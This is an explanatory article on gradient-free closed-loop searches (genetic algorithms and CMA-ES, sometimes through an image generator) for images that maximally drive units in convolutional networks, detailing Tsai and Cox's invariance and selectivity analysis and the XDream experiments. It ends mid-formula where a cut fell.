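# Gradient-free search for the stimuli that drive units in deep convolutional networks

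## What a unit's tuning is, and how a closed-loop search explores it

Gradient-free stimulus search finds images that strongly activate a single artificial neuron in a deep neural network. A program shows the network a batch of images, records the neuron's output for each one, and uses those outputs to create the next batch. It doesn't use the network's internal connections or the gradient, which describes how slightly changing each pixel would change the neuron's output. Neurophysiologists developed the approach for living brains, where experimenters can record a cell's output but little else. Since about 2015, researchers have also used it on artificial networks, partly to test the method and partly to learn what their neurons respond to.

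### Units, receptive fields and activations

The networks concerned are convolutional neural networks, most of which classify photographs. Each is a stack of layers, and each layer contains many small computing elements called units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, very often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation. Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, name two features that distinguish a convolutional layer from one in which every unit connects to every unit below. Each unit connects only to a small neighbourhood in the layer below, and units at different positions share the same weights. One set of weights, called a filter, therefore responds to the same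 pattern wherever it appears in the image.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In the first layer this is the size of the filter, which is 11 by 11 pixels in CaffeNet, a variant of the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. Receptive fields grow with depth. If every filter is 3 pixels wide, a unit in the second layer covers 5 pixels across and a unit in the third covers 7. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring outputs, speed up this growth, and a unit in the last layers depends on the whole picture. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled photographs until the final layer gives the right category. Celeghin and colleagues point out that it imposes no particular structure on the computations between the image and the category. First-layer filters usually turn out to detect oriented edges, and deeper units detect more complex patterns, but an experimenter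 has to find out which patterns a given deep unit detects.

### The tuning landscape

Once training has fixed the weights, a unit's activation depends only on the image, so the unit is a function f that takes an image x and returns a number f(x). The unit's tuning is the whole of this function. An image is a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, so a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels is a point in a space of 154,587 dimensions. Tsai and Cox (2015), who searched directly over pixels in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, call the graph of f the "tuning landscape". All possible images form the ground, with similar images close together, and the activation is the height above it. A peak is an image from which every small change lowers the activation, and a landscape may have many peaks of different heights. Away from a peak, the activation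 stays nearly the same in some directions (invariance) and drops quickly in others (selectivity).

For example, a toy unit with two input pixels might have the activation f(x) = max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), where the pixel values x₁ and x₂ are positive for brighter than grey and negative for darker. Half of this landscape is flat at height zero, and the other half is a tilted plane that rises without end, because doubling the contrast of an image that activates the unit doubles the activation. Tsai and Cox remove this uninteresting kind of improvement by comparing only images of equal energy, meaning equal distance from the origin. Among images at distance 1, the toy unit has a single peak at (0.6, 0.8), where f = 1.

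For this unit, the formula gives the peak directly. We can't read the peak of a unit several layers deep off a formula, and there are too many possible images to test them all. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) counted the possible images in a patch of 100 by 100 pixels. If each of the 10,000 pixels is black or white, there are 2 to the power 10,000 images, or about 10³⁰¹⁰. With 256 shades of grey there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸², and in ordinary 8-bit colour about 10⁷²²⁴⁷. Even a black-and-white patch of 10 by 10 pixels allows about 1.3 × 10³⁰ images, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to get through them. Natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all images, but there are still far too many to test, and an experimenter who tests only photographs assumes that the best stimulus looks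 like one.

### The closed loop

The experimenter must therefore sample the landscape and choose the samples well. In an open-loop experiment, the experimenter chooses all the images beforehand, whereas in a closed loop the responses to one batch determine the next. The program starts with a batch of images, often random ones, passes each through the network and records the unit's activation. It then ranks the images, generates new candidates that resemble the best ones with some random variation, and repeats the cycle. For instance, in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) began each of their experiments on monkeys with 30 randomly chosen images, and a search algorithm used the responses to produce the next set.

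This is a case of black-box search, which Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, defines as optimisation in which the values returned for tested points are the only accessible information about the function. Search effort is therefore naturally measured by the number of points tested. For a unit, the evaluation budget is the number of images the search may show before it has to stop. The optimised image is the best one found within that budget. It may not be the best image that exists, and Hansen does not include finding the global optimum in the stated objective because doing so is often neither feasible nor relevant in practice. The search also relies on similar images tending to have similar activations. If every image's activation were unrelated to those of its neighbours, ranking one batch would not help in choosing the next, and the search would do no better than picking at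 random.

Closed-loop search is older than deep networks. In 1974 Erich Harth and Evangelia Tzanakou described Alopex, a procedure for mapping the receptive fields of visual neurons. It changes all elements of a light pattern at once, partly at random, and biases each element's next change according to whether its last one coincided with a stronger or a weaker response. In 2008 Yukako Yamane, Charles Connor and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve three-dimensional shapes for neurons in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Ponce and colleagues credit this group with pioneering the genetic approach there and were inspired by it, but they have a reservation about the stimuli. Yamane's shapes varied along dimensions that the experimenters had defined, such as curvature and orientation, so the search could not find a neuron's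 preference for anything else. An older open-loop technique, which shows noise and averages the patterns that preceded a response, makes fewer assumptions about shape. Ponce and colleagues note, however, that it has yielded little in higher visual areas because an average cannot capture non-linear behaviour.

### Two rules for choosing the next images

A genetic algorithm holds a population of candidates, keeps the best, recombines them and mutates the offspring. The version that Ponce and colleagues ran on neurons had a population of 40, each candidate being a list of 4,096 numbers from which a separate network drew an image. After each round, the program expressed every response in standard deviations above or below the round's average, halved that figure and converted the results into probabilities of becoming a parent. A candidate one standard deviation above average was therefore only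 about 1.65 times as likely to be picked as an average one. The ten best candidates passed unchanged into the next round, so recombination could not lose them. The other 30 places went to children of two parents, one contributing three quarters of the numbers and the other a quarter. Each number in a child then had a one-in-four chance of mutation, a random shift drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.75, which introduced values that no parent had.

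The other common rule, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), retains no individual candidates at all. What it carries from one batch to the next is the description of a cloud: a centre m, an overall width σ, and a covariance matrix C that specifies in which directions the cloud is stretched. Each new candidate is a random draw from the cloud,

x = m + σ · N(0, C),

where N(0, C) stands for Gaussian noise of shape C. Hansen writes the method for finding minima, so a search for strong activation flips the sign.

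After each batch, the search updates the centre, matrix and width of the cloud. The centre moves to a weighted average of the best candidates, typically the better half, with the highest-ranked weighted most. The matrix changes to stretch the cloud along the steps from the old centre to those candidates, which makes similar steps more likely next time. The matrix update also uses a running sum of the centre's recent moves, called the "evolution path", which *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) compares to momentum in gradient descent. The width, σ, depends on the length of a similar path. When recent moves point the same way, this path is longer than random moves would produce, and σ grows so that the search can cover the same distance in fewer, larger steps. When the moves cancel out, σ shrinks.

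One step on the two-pixel unit can be done by hand. Suppose the centre is at (0, 0), where f = 0, and the four samples are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), though a real cloud would be less regular. They score 0.6, 0.8, 0 and 0. Averaging the best two with equal weights moves the centre to (0.5, 0.5), where f = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. That is below the best sample's 0.8, so the program has to record that sample separately. However, the new centre points in a better direction than any of the samples. Scaled to length 1, it becomes (0.71, 0.71) and scores 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. If the better sample counts twice as much as the other, the centre moves to (0.33, 0.67) instead, where f = 0.73.

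The cloud's shape changes too. Suppose the update takes 80 per cent of the old round cloud and adds 20 per cent of a line along the move just made, scaled to unit length. The variance is then 1.0 along the diagonal from the origin through (0.5, 0.5) and 0.8 across it, so the next batch spreads more widely uphill and downhill than sideways.

This calculation used only the order of the scores. If the unit had returned 6 and 800 instead of 0.6 and 0.8, the centre would have moved to the same spot. Hansen lists this among the method's invariances, and it is useful here because activations in different layers can differ greatly in scale. The genetic algorithm above is more sensitive to the values themselves, since its probabilities depend on how far apart the responses are. Neither rule can use a batch in which every image scores zero, because the scores don't distinguish the images. This would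 have happened if all four samples had fallen on the flat half of the landscape.

Neither rule is guaranteed to find the highest peak. According to Hansen, small batches usually make CMA-ES converge faster, while large ones help it avoid minor peaks. Controlling σ keeps the cloud from collapsing too early, but the search can still end on a local optimum. For a list of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the learning rates Hansen recommends for it are roughly inversely proportional to the square of the dimension, so the cloud can change shape only slowly.

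### Searching through an image generator

Almost every point in pixel space is noise, so a search over pixels has to build contours and surfaces from individual pixels. Many later experiments therefore put an image generator between the search and the unit. A generator G is a trained network that turns a list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image. The search varies z, the generator produces the image G(z), and the unit responds with f(G(z)). The loop is unchanged, but the landscape it explores is now defined over codes instead of pixels.

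The most commonly used generator is DeePSiM, which Dosovitskiy and Brox introduced in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) and which takes its name from the "perceptual similarity metrics" in that title. They originally built it to invert AlexNet. A photograph passed through AlexNet up to its sixth layer, fc6, produces 4,096 activations, and the generator has to reconstruct the photograph from them. Many images produce nearly the same activations, so a network that minimises pixel-by-pixel error averages over all the plausible images and produces a blur.

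To fix this, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the generator on a weighted sum of three errors. The first is the ordinary pixel error. The second is a feature error, the squared distance between the activations that the original and the reconstruction produce in a fixed network, which in the main version is AlexNet up to its fifth convolutional layer. The third is adversarial. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, and the generator's error falls as the discriminator classifies its output as a photograph. When they removed the adversarial term, the reconstructions were very noisy. When they removed the pixel term, the method still worked well, but artefacts appeared at the borders and training became less stable. The training images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the generator, three fully connected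 layers process the code, and a series of layers then expands a 4-by-4 grid, doubling its width six times, into a picture 256 pixels wide.

A search no longer needs the encoder that produced the codes, because any 4,096 numbers will yield an image. The image consists of 196,608 numbers, so the search space has 48 times fewer dimensions than pixel space. Rose and colleagues stress that codes unlike any in training still give pictures, often arrangements of contours, spots and textures that depict no particular object, and they therefore regard this generator as more expressive than conventional ones. A search can easily reach such codes, since the fc6 activations used in training were never negative, whereas about half of the entries in a Gaussian cloud around zero are. However, the search can only find images that the generator can produce, and a peak in code space need not be a peak in pixel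 space, because some small changes to the pixels cannot be made by changing the code.

In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) paired this generator with a genetic algorithm and tested the combination on networks. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) run CMA-ES both on DeePSiM's 4,096-number code and on the 256-number code of BigGAN, a generator that produces photograph-like images of objects.

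### Three routes to a strong stimulus

On an artificial network, where gradients are available, the standard method is gradient ascent, which is usually much faster than black-box search. Backpropagation works backwards from the unit through all the weights to compute the slope of f in every pixel at once. The program then moves the image in the direction that increases f, and repeats. On the toy unit at (1, 0), where f = 0.6, the gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Adding it to the image gives (1.6, 0.8), which, scaled back to length 1, becomes (0.89, 0.45) and scores 0.89. Estimating the same slopes from outputs alone, one pixel or code entry at a time, takes one test for the starting point and one more for each dimension, or 4,097 images for a single step in DeePSiM's code space. However, at (−1, 0), on the flat plain, the gradient is zero and gives no direction, while a wide enough cloud of samples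 might reach the slope.

Gradient ascent needs the complete weights and architecture, which no one has for a brain. One substitute is to record a neuron's responses to a large set of images, fit an artificial network to those responses, run gradient ascent on the fitted model, and test the resulting images on the neuron. Xiao and Kreiman compare this with a direct search guided by the neuron's own responses. A fitted model has gradients and, once trained, can be queried without limit. But gradient ascent moves away from the images used to fit the model, into regions where no data support its predictions, so an image that excites the model may not excite the neuron. Direct search avoids that error because every score is a real response, but each query uses up limited recording time. Xiao and Kreiman suggest combining the two.

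Tsai and Cox deliberately ignored the gradients available in artificial networks because they were using those networks to test methods that could carry over to biological neurons. Artificial units also allow more extensive tests. A recording session lasts a few hours, while a program can repeat a search on hundreds of units, from different starting points and with different settings. It can also compare the result with the unit's activations to more than a million photographs, too many to show an animal. For first-layer units, the best image follows directly from the filter's weights, so the experimenter can check the search against a known answer. Wang and Ponce tested their search on network units before turning to monkeys. In those tests, they found that BigGAN's code space calls for an exploration step of 0.06 to 0.4, compared with 3.0 for DeePSiM. With the step adjusted, the same algorithm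 worked in both spaces.

A search that succeeds on a network unit may fail on a neuron simply because the neuron's responses are less stable. The unit returns the same number every time it receives the same image, whereas a neuron's response varies from one showing to the next and can weaken over a session. Like brains, some artificial networks are closed to inspection, because their owners offer them only through an interface that returns outputs and no weights. Xiao and Kreiman note that researchers who attack such networks with misleading inputs face the same choice between querying the target directly and building a substitute.

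## Searching pixel by pixel in networks with random weights

Tsai and Cox's program set the brightness of every pixel directly, without an image generator. This was feasible because the images were tiny. A unit in their one-level networks received a greyscale patch of 11 by 11 pixels, so the search had to choose N = 121 numbers. In their two-level networks, the patch was 21 by 21 pixels, or N = 441. They built 100 networks of each depth, each with 32 units at the top. They wanted to know why deep networks do better than shallow ones, and why some networks do better than others of the same depth.

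### Networks without training

All 200 networks had random, untrained filters. A program can generate such networks quickly and in many designs, which suits a study that compares networks. Pinto and Cox, in *Beyond Simple Features* (2011), had already generated nearly 13,000 networks of this kind and kept the few that were best at matching faces. Each level in their design slides its filters across the input, clips the results to a set range, pools the results from neighbouring positions, and divides each pooled value by the activity around it. Pooling can mean averaging the neighbours, taking the square root of their summed squares, or using a higher power, which gives a result close to the largest value.

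*Characterizing Visual Representations within Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tsai and Cox, 2016), a shorter account, describes their own version. Filters and pooling windows were 3, 5, 7 or 9 positions wide, and negative filter outputs were set to zero. Pooling a filter 5 pixels wide over 7 neighbouring positions, for example, covers 11 pixels across. The two-level networks had 8 to 64 filters in the first level and 32 in the second.

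They scored each network by how accurately a simple linear classifier could use its outputs to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Only the classifier was trained. The 6,000 pairs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of face photographs. Accuracies ranged from roughly 66 to 78 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The two-level networks had a higher average accuracy and a higher maximum.

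Later work also found structured preferences in untrained networks. For example, *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* used the XDream search to visualize what face-selective units in such a network prefer.

### Why the search stays on a sphere

As with the two-pixel toy unit, more contrast means more activation in any unit that only filters, rectifies and pools. For every positive number a,

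f(ax) = a · f(x).

Dividing by the neighbours' activity changes this, because doubling the contrast can double both the unit's value and the divisor. The activation then stays level as the contrast rises, and we learn no more from this about the pattern the unit prefers.

Tsai and Cox restricted the search to images of equal energy, which form a sphere around the uniform grey image. In the experiments the radius matched the average energy of the face images, but the formulas are simpler with a radius of 1. CMA-ES ran without any restriction, and the program rescaled each candidate onto the sphere before presenting it to the unit.

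A more general result also places the best image at the edge of the set of images the experimenter allows. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, review a theorem they published in 2008 about layered networks. It applies when every unit's output rises with its summed input, no layer has more units than the layer below, and the weights between layers are non-degenerate, meaning that no unit's weights are a mixture of the weights of other units in its layer. In such a network, no image in the interior of the permitted set is a peak. If the experimenter permits all images up to some maximum energy, the best one has exactly that energy.

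The proof shows that the gradient, which would be zero at any interior peak, is never zero. Backpropagation starts with a non-zero number at the top unit. At each layer, it multiplies by the slopes of the units' output functions, which are all positive, and then adds up the units' weights in proportion to the results. Because no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others', this sum is never zero. Every interior image can therefore be changed slightly to increase the top unit's response.

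A wider middle layer removes this guarantee. For example, with a single pixel x, two middle units could output s(x + 1) and s(x − 1), where s is a symmetrical S-shaped curve, and the top unit could subtract the second output from the first. Both outputs increase with x, but their difference peaks at x = 0, where their slopes are equal.

DiMattina and Zhang point out that only the units feeding the one under study count, so a network can widen overall and still qualify. A one-level unit with a 5-pixel filter pools 7 by 7 positions, so it has 49 filter outputs, fewer than its 121 pixels. A two-level unit may draw on 64 first-level filters, whose outputs outnumber its 441 pixels if it uses each filter at seven or more positions. Rectifiers also break the first condition because they are flat for negative inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover these networks, although the contrast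 argument above leads to the same sphere. Neither argument determines where the best image lies on the sphere or how many peaks there are.

Tsai and Cox began each search from the best of 1,000 noise images, which varied in their balance of coarse and fine detail. CMA-ES then tested up to 100N images. Tsai and Cox ran each search twice and kept the better result. Starting from the best noise image saves time, but it favours peaks in the unit's response that are broad enough for random noise to land on their slopes.

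### Paths away from the optimised image

The optimised image doesn't show how the activation falls around it. Estimating the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, can show this because it gives the curvature of the landscape in every direction. The flattest directions are the unit's invariances and the steepest are its selectivities. However, the matrix has 97,461 distinct entries for N = 441, and it describes the landscape only close to the peak.

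Tsai and Cox searched at fixed distances instead. On a sphere, distance is an angle. If x̂ is the optimised image, the images at angle δ from it form a ring, like a circle of latitude around a pole:

x_δ = cos(δ) · x̂ + sin(δ) · u,

where u is any image of length 1 perpendicular to x̂. On each ring, one search looks for the highest activation and another for the lowest. The highest points on successive rings make up the invariance path, and the lowest make up the selectivity path. The rings lay at 0.1π, 0.2π, 0.3π, 0.4π and 0.5π, or 18 to 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, every image is the negative of one already covered.

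CMA-ES proposes images anywhere in pixel space, so the program must move each candidate onto the ring. It removes the part of the candidate that lies along x̂, scales the remainder to length 1 and uses the result as u. Suppose an image has three pixels, x̂ is (1, 0, 0), δ is 0.3π and the candidate is (0.5, 3, 4). Removing the part along x̂ leaves (0, 3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Since cos 0.3π = 0.588 and sin 0.3π = 0.809, the unit receives 0.588x̂ + 0.809u, which is (0.588, 0.485, 0.647).

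Without this step, a search for high activation would return to x̂. Each search was limited to 20N images and started from the result on the previous ring, which saved time and made the path more continuous. Ten years later, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) applied a different invariance search to hidden units of a trained network.

The fitness-distance diagram plots the activation on both paths against the angle. In optimisation, "fitness" means a score. In the 2016 account, Tsai and Cox divide each activation by the activation at x̂, so both curves start at 1. The invariance curve of a highly invariant unit stays near 1, and the selectivity curve of a highly selective unit drops quickly.

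### Simple units on the diagram

The reference case is a linear unit, f(x) = w · x, with w of length 1. Its best image is w. Any image at angle δ from w gives an activation of cos δ for every choice of u, because u is perpendicular to w and adds nothing to the activation. At 0.3π the activation is 0.588 on both paths. Tsai and Cox use this cosine curve as the baseline, so a linear unit has zero invariance and zero selectivity by definition.

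A quadrature pair combines two perpendicular filters of length 1, such as two striped patterns shifted by a quarter of a cycle:

f(x) = √((w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)²).

One of its best images is w₁, with an activation of 1. On the ring around w₁, the squared activation is cos²δ + sin²δ · (w₂ · u)². If u is w₂, this equals 1 at every angle, so the activation stays constant along the invariance path as the stripes slide sideways. If u is perpendicular to w₂, the second term is zero and the activation is cos δ, which is 0.588 at δ = 0.3π. The selectivity path therefore follows the baseline.

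Adding a threshold makes the linear unit more selective but less invariant. The unit max(0, w · x − 0.5)/0.5 still scores 1 at its best image, but at 0.3π (54 degrees) it scores (0.588 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.176 on both paths, and from 60 degrees onwards it scores 0. Applying the same threshold to the output of a quadrature pair gives a unit that is both selective and invariant.

| Unit | Highest activation at 0.3π | Lowest activation at 0.3π |
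|---|---:|---:|
| Linear | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| Quadrature pair | 1 | 0.588 |
| Thresholded linear | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| Thresholded quadrature pair | 1 | 0.176 |

### One level and two levels compared

The one-level units in Tsai and Cox's experiment behaved like quadrature pairs. On average, their invariance curve stayed high, while their selectivity curve lay on the cosine baseline. Most of their optimised images were simple striped patches. The stripes mainly shifted position along the invariance paths, and the selectivity paths led towards meaningless noise.

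The two-level units also had high invariance curves, but their selectivity curves fell well below the baseline. Their optimised images contained more texture, and both paths were elaborate deformations of shape. In many of the searches for these images, the score fell before rising to its final value, which Tsai and Cox take as a sign of a more complicated landscape.

*On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) explains the stripes. It analyses a unit that applies one filter at every position, wrapping around at the edges, and adds up the squared results. Any image can be described as a sum of striped gratings of different frequencies. The unit's activation is a weighted sum of the energies of those gratings, with each weight set by how strongly the filter contains that frequency. When the total energy is fixed, the activation is highest if all of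 it goes into the filter's strongest frequency, so the best image is a plain grating even if the filter looks like noise. The position of the stripes doesn't affect the activation, so the unit is in effect a quadrature pair, with a sine and a cosine grating as its two filters.

Real filters don't wrap around, and Saxe and colleagues also bound the error that comes from assuming they do. The bound shrinks as the patch grows, but for filters of 3 to 9 pixels in an 11-pixel patch it exceeds the highest activation the unit can reach, so here the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it. Tsai and Cox's units also rectified the filter outputs, and only some of them pooled squares.

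The lack of extra selectivity follows more directly from the architecture. If a unit filters, rectifies and pools, with 49 copies of its filter at different positions in the patch, then at least 72 independent directions in the 121-dimensional space are perpendicular to every copy. Moving from x̂ along one of these directions adds nothing to any filter output, so every output and the pooled activation shrink by the factor cos δ. The selectivity path can therefore always get down to the baseline.

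It can't go any lower, because the activation of such a unit is a convex function of the image, so its graph never goes below a tangent plane. The tangent plane at x̂ is the landscape of a linear unit whose best image is x̂, and its height on the ring is cos δ. The selectivity path must therefore lie exactly on the baseline, whatever random numbers the filter contains. This argument ignores normalisation, but the measured curves agree with it.

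In their 2016 account, Tsai and Cox call the result surprising. They checked it by rotating the optimised stripes by hand, since such units are known to be sensitive to orientation, and the activation fell no faster than on the paths their search had found. "Zero selectivity" therefore means that these units do stop responding when an image differs enough from the preferred one, but no sooner than a linear unit would.

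The noise on the selectivity paths also makes sense. For a quadrature pair with 121 pixels, a random direction at 0.3π typically gives an activation of about 0.592, close to the minimum possible value of 0.588, so almost any noise pattern lowers the activation nearly as far as possible. For the two-level units, random directions lowered the activation much less than the selectivity path did, so the steepest drops must lie along particular patterns.

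A second level can produce such drops by subtracting one first-level output from another, because the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. For example, the unit max(0, w₁ · x − |w₂ · x|) peaks at w₁. At an angle of 0.3π from w₁ towards w₂, its input is 0.588 − 0.809, which is negative, so its activation is zero. Division by neighbouring activity could also contribute. Tsai and Cox did not isolate the operation responsible, but they found that placing dots around the edge of an optimised image lowered the activation. In preliminary tests, this effect disappeared when they removed an early normalisation step.

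### How large the differences were

For a statistical comparison, Tsai and Cox reduced each unit to four numbers. They report the difference between the 3,200 one-level and 3,200 two-level units as d′, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

Selectivity differed most, with a d′ of 4.73, and invariance least, with 0.42. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen two-level unit would be more invariant than a randomly chosen one-level unit about 62 per cent of the time. It would be more selective more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The measure behind both figures is the path potential, the area between a unit's curve and the baseline after the arccosine has turned each activation back into an angle:

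potential = (2/π) ∫ |arccos f(x_δ) − δ| dδ, with δ running from 0 to π/2.

The printed formula for this quantity has a maximum below 1, although the paper gives its range as 0 to 1. A perfectly invariant unit has f = 1 everywhere, so the integrand is δ, the integral is π²/8 and the potential is π/4, or about 0.785. A unit that drops to zero immediately reaches the same value on its selectivity path. The 2016 version omits the factor 2/π, which makes the maximum 1.23. Dividing the integral by π²/8 would give the stated range. The error does not affect the comparison, because multiplying every value by a constant changes neither d′ nor a correlation.

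The absolute value in the formula is more awkward. For the thresholded linear unit, the activation on the invariance path at 0.3π is 0.176, whose arccosine is 0.444π. The formula counts the 0.144π difference as invariance, although this unit is less invariant than the baseline. The measured invariance curves stayed high on average, so the problem probably affected few units.

Invariance capacity (d′ = 3.67) measures how many different invariant images a unit has. Twenty searches on the ring at 0.1π each return an image, and the measure is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix that holds all twenty. For images of length 1, twenty identical images give 4.47. A quadrature pair has only two invariant images on that ring, one for each direction in which the stripes can slide, and ten of each give 5.64. Twenty images that lie in mutually perpendicular directions from x̂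 give about 10.1.

Spectral complexity (d′ = 1.63) measures the optimised image itself by adding up the strengths of its frequency components. Because the energy is fixed, an image with all its energy in one component scores 1, while one that spreads its energy evenly over four components of strength 0.5 scores 2.

The two-level units differed from the one-level units in patch size as well as depth. Their larger patches have room for more frequencies and more directions of change. Tsai and Cox rescaled the measures to a common range, but that may not remove the whole effect of patch size on complexity and capacity. The selectivity result is less open to this doubt, because a one-level unit that only filters, rectifies and pools can't fall below the cosine baseline at any patch size. Enlarging its patch would therefore not have given it the selectivity of the two-level units.

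### Which networks match faces best

To compare the 100 two-level networks with one another, Tsai and Cox treated the 32 units of each network as a group. They showed the network a reference image, recorded the list r of 32 activations, and defined an imaginary unit with the activation

e^(−‖f(x) − r‖),

where f(x) is the list of activations for a new image x. The imaginary unit scores 1 for any image that reproduces all 32 numbers, and less the further the numbers are from r. The same search then works on a whole group of units. Sixteen face patches served as references.

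Encoding specificity was the best single predictor of face-matching accuracy, accounting for 41 per cent of the variance in the networks' accuracy ranking (R² = 0.41). For each reference patch, ten searches started from noise and looked for an image that produced the same 32 activations. Encoding specificity is the average structural similarity between the resulting images and the original patch. Structural similarity compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. A low score means that the network gives nearly the same output for images that look different. Networks that matched faces more accurately allowed closer reconstructions, although nobody had trained them to reconstruct images.

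Explanation power came next, with R² = 0.36. It measures how strongly face patches overlap with the units' optimised images, based on the best-matching 1 per cent of 10,000 patches. No single patch looked much like an optimised image, but in the best networks the average of the top 100 did. Some of that resemblance comes from selecting patches for their overlap with the image, because each contains a little of the same pattern, which averaging preserves while the rest cancels out. Selection alone doesn't explain why the resemblance was much weaker in the worst network.

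Tsai and Cox used two measures of alignment to test whether a network's invariant and selective directions match the ways in which face images vary. They computed the principal components of face patches, the patterns that account for most of the variation, and checked whether a path image needed only a few of these components or small contributions from all of them. Good alignment corresponded to changes in lighting or facial structure, and poor alignment to noise. Alignment predicted accuracy with R² = 0.31 for the selectivity paths and 0.19 for the invariance paths.

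The amount of invariance mattered less, and networks with more of it performed slightly worse. The rank correlation with accuracy was −0.31 for invariance potential (R² = 0.10) and −0.39 for invariance capacity (R² = 0.15). Tsai and Cox attribute the negative correlation for capacity to poor networks producing noisier invariant images, since differences in noise count as diversity. Selectivity potential, which had clearly separated one-level from two-level units, had a correlation of only −0.24 (R² = 0.06). Its sign is hard to interpret because the formula printed for groups of units gives a higher value when the activations change less.

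Together, the seven measures gave an R² of 0.71. Seven predictors fitted to 100 networks would reach about 0.07 by chance, and the standard adjustment for the number of predictors lowers 0.71 only to about 0.69, so overfitting from having too many predictors isn't a serious worry. But Tsai and Cox did not test whether the fitted combination holds for new networks or another task. The correlations also don't show that changing a network's encoding specificity would change its accuracy.

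The shape of a unit's landscape predicted less than how that landscape related to the images in the task, which suggests that the faces themselves matter. The four measures of individual units, averaged within each network, gave an R² of only 0.34, and adding them to the other seven measures raised R² from 0.71 to 0.73.

### Missed peaks and the cost of a search

A small fraction of the invariance searches found images with a higher activation than the supposed optimum. This is direct evidence that both of the original searches had missed the highest peak. Tsai and Cox attribute these results to the networks' complicated landscapes and the extra searching at each new angle, and report no noticeable effect on the statistics.

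For these units, however, high activation on a distant ring doesn't show that the unit is insensitive to the change, because the search there may have found the slope of a higher hill than the one x̂ is on. The path potential is also undefined in such cases, since no real angle has a cosine above 1. The number of these cases is a lower bound on the number of missed peaks, because the path searches, each with only a fifth of the original search's budget, may have missed higher hills too.

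Tsai and Cox argued for using the method on real neurons because the number of measurements it needs grows in proportion to N, while the number needed for a full Hessian grows in proportion to N². They also expected CMA-ES to tolerate noisy responses, because it averages over many candidates.

The budgets are still large. At 100N, one search for the optimised image of a two-level unit may test 44,100 images, compared with 12,100 for a one-level unit. Xiao and Kreiman describe 10,000 presentations as within reach of a typical neuroscience experiment, so a single search could take more than four experiments on the same neuron. Each ring adds up to 8,820 images per path, or 88,200 for five rings and both paths. With the first search, that makes 132,300 images for one unit, before any repetition. These are upper limits, since CMA-ES can stop early once its cloud becomes very small.

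At this size, the advantage over the Hessian is also slight. The paths take 88,200 images and the matrix has 97,461 distinct entries, although the paths reach much further from the peak. The gap widens for larger images, but the number of images needed also grows. For a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, a budget of 100 images per dimension means about 15.5 million images for a single optimum search.

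## Searching with an image generator in trained networks

XDream pairs a genetic algorithm with the DeePSiM generator. Each search tested 10,000 images, or about 2.4 for each of the 4,096 numbers in the generator's input code, whereas Tsai and Cox had allowed up to 100 per pixel. The networks XDream searched had been trained on photographs, while Tsai and Cox's had random filters.

### First tests on CaffeNet

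CaffeNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and three fully connected layers, fc6 to fc8. The last layer, fc8, has 1,000 units, one for each category the network learned to recognise. Ponce and colleagues chose 100 units at random from each of four layers: conv2, conv4, fc6 and fc8. In the convolutional layers they used only the unit at the centre of the image for each filter, since a filter's other units apply the same weights at other positions. Most of the rise in activation came within the first 200 of 500 rounds.

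For first-layer units, they compared the optimised images with those calculated from the filters' weights. Each colour channel of a pixel can range from 0 to 1, so the best image sets a channel to 1 where its weight is positive and to 0 where its weight is negative. For example, a pixel with weights of 0.3 for red, −0.2 for green and 0.1 for blue should be magenta, with full red, no green and full blue. The optimised images resembled the calculated ones, though an exact match isn't expected because a pixel with weights close to zero hardly affects the activation.

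For deeper units, Ponce and colleagues recorded each unit's activation for all 1,431,167 images in a standard ImageNet collection, which included CaffeNet's training photographs. Most of the optimised images produced higher activations than any image in the collection. *Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks*, an early version of the study by Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, gives the figures for the fc8 unit that detects honeycombs. The three best photographs produced activations of 27.60, 26.97 and 26.62, and the optimised image produced 37.56, 36 per cent more than the best photograph.

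### Seven networks and 28 layers

Xiao and Kreiman then ran the search on seven networks. Besides CaffeNet, they used two versions of ResNet, with 152 and 269 layers, and three networks of the Inception family (Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2). The seventh, PlacesCNN, has CaffeNet's architecture but was trained on pictures of scenes instead of ImageNet's objects. They tested 100 units in each of four layers per network (early, middle, late and output). Each search had 500 rounds of 20 images, so testing all of the roughly 2,800 units took about 28 million images.

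The genetic algorithm differed in some details from the one used on monkeys. As Xiao and Kreiman explained in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (2019), every code in a new round is the child of two parents, and a code with activation y becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

exp(s · (y − y_min) / σ_y),

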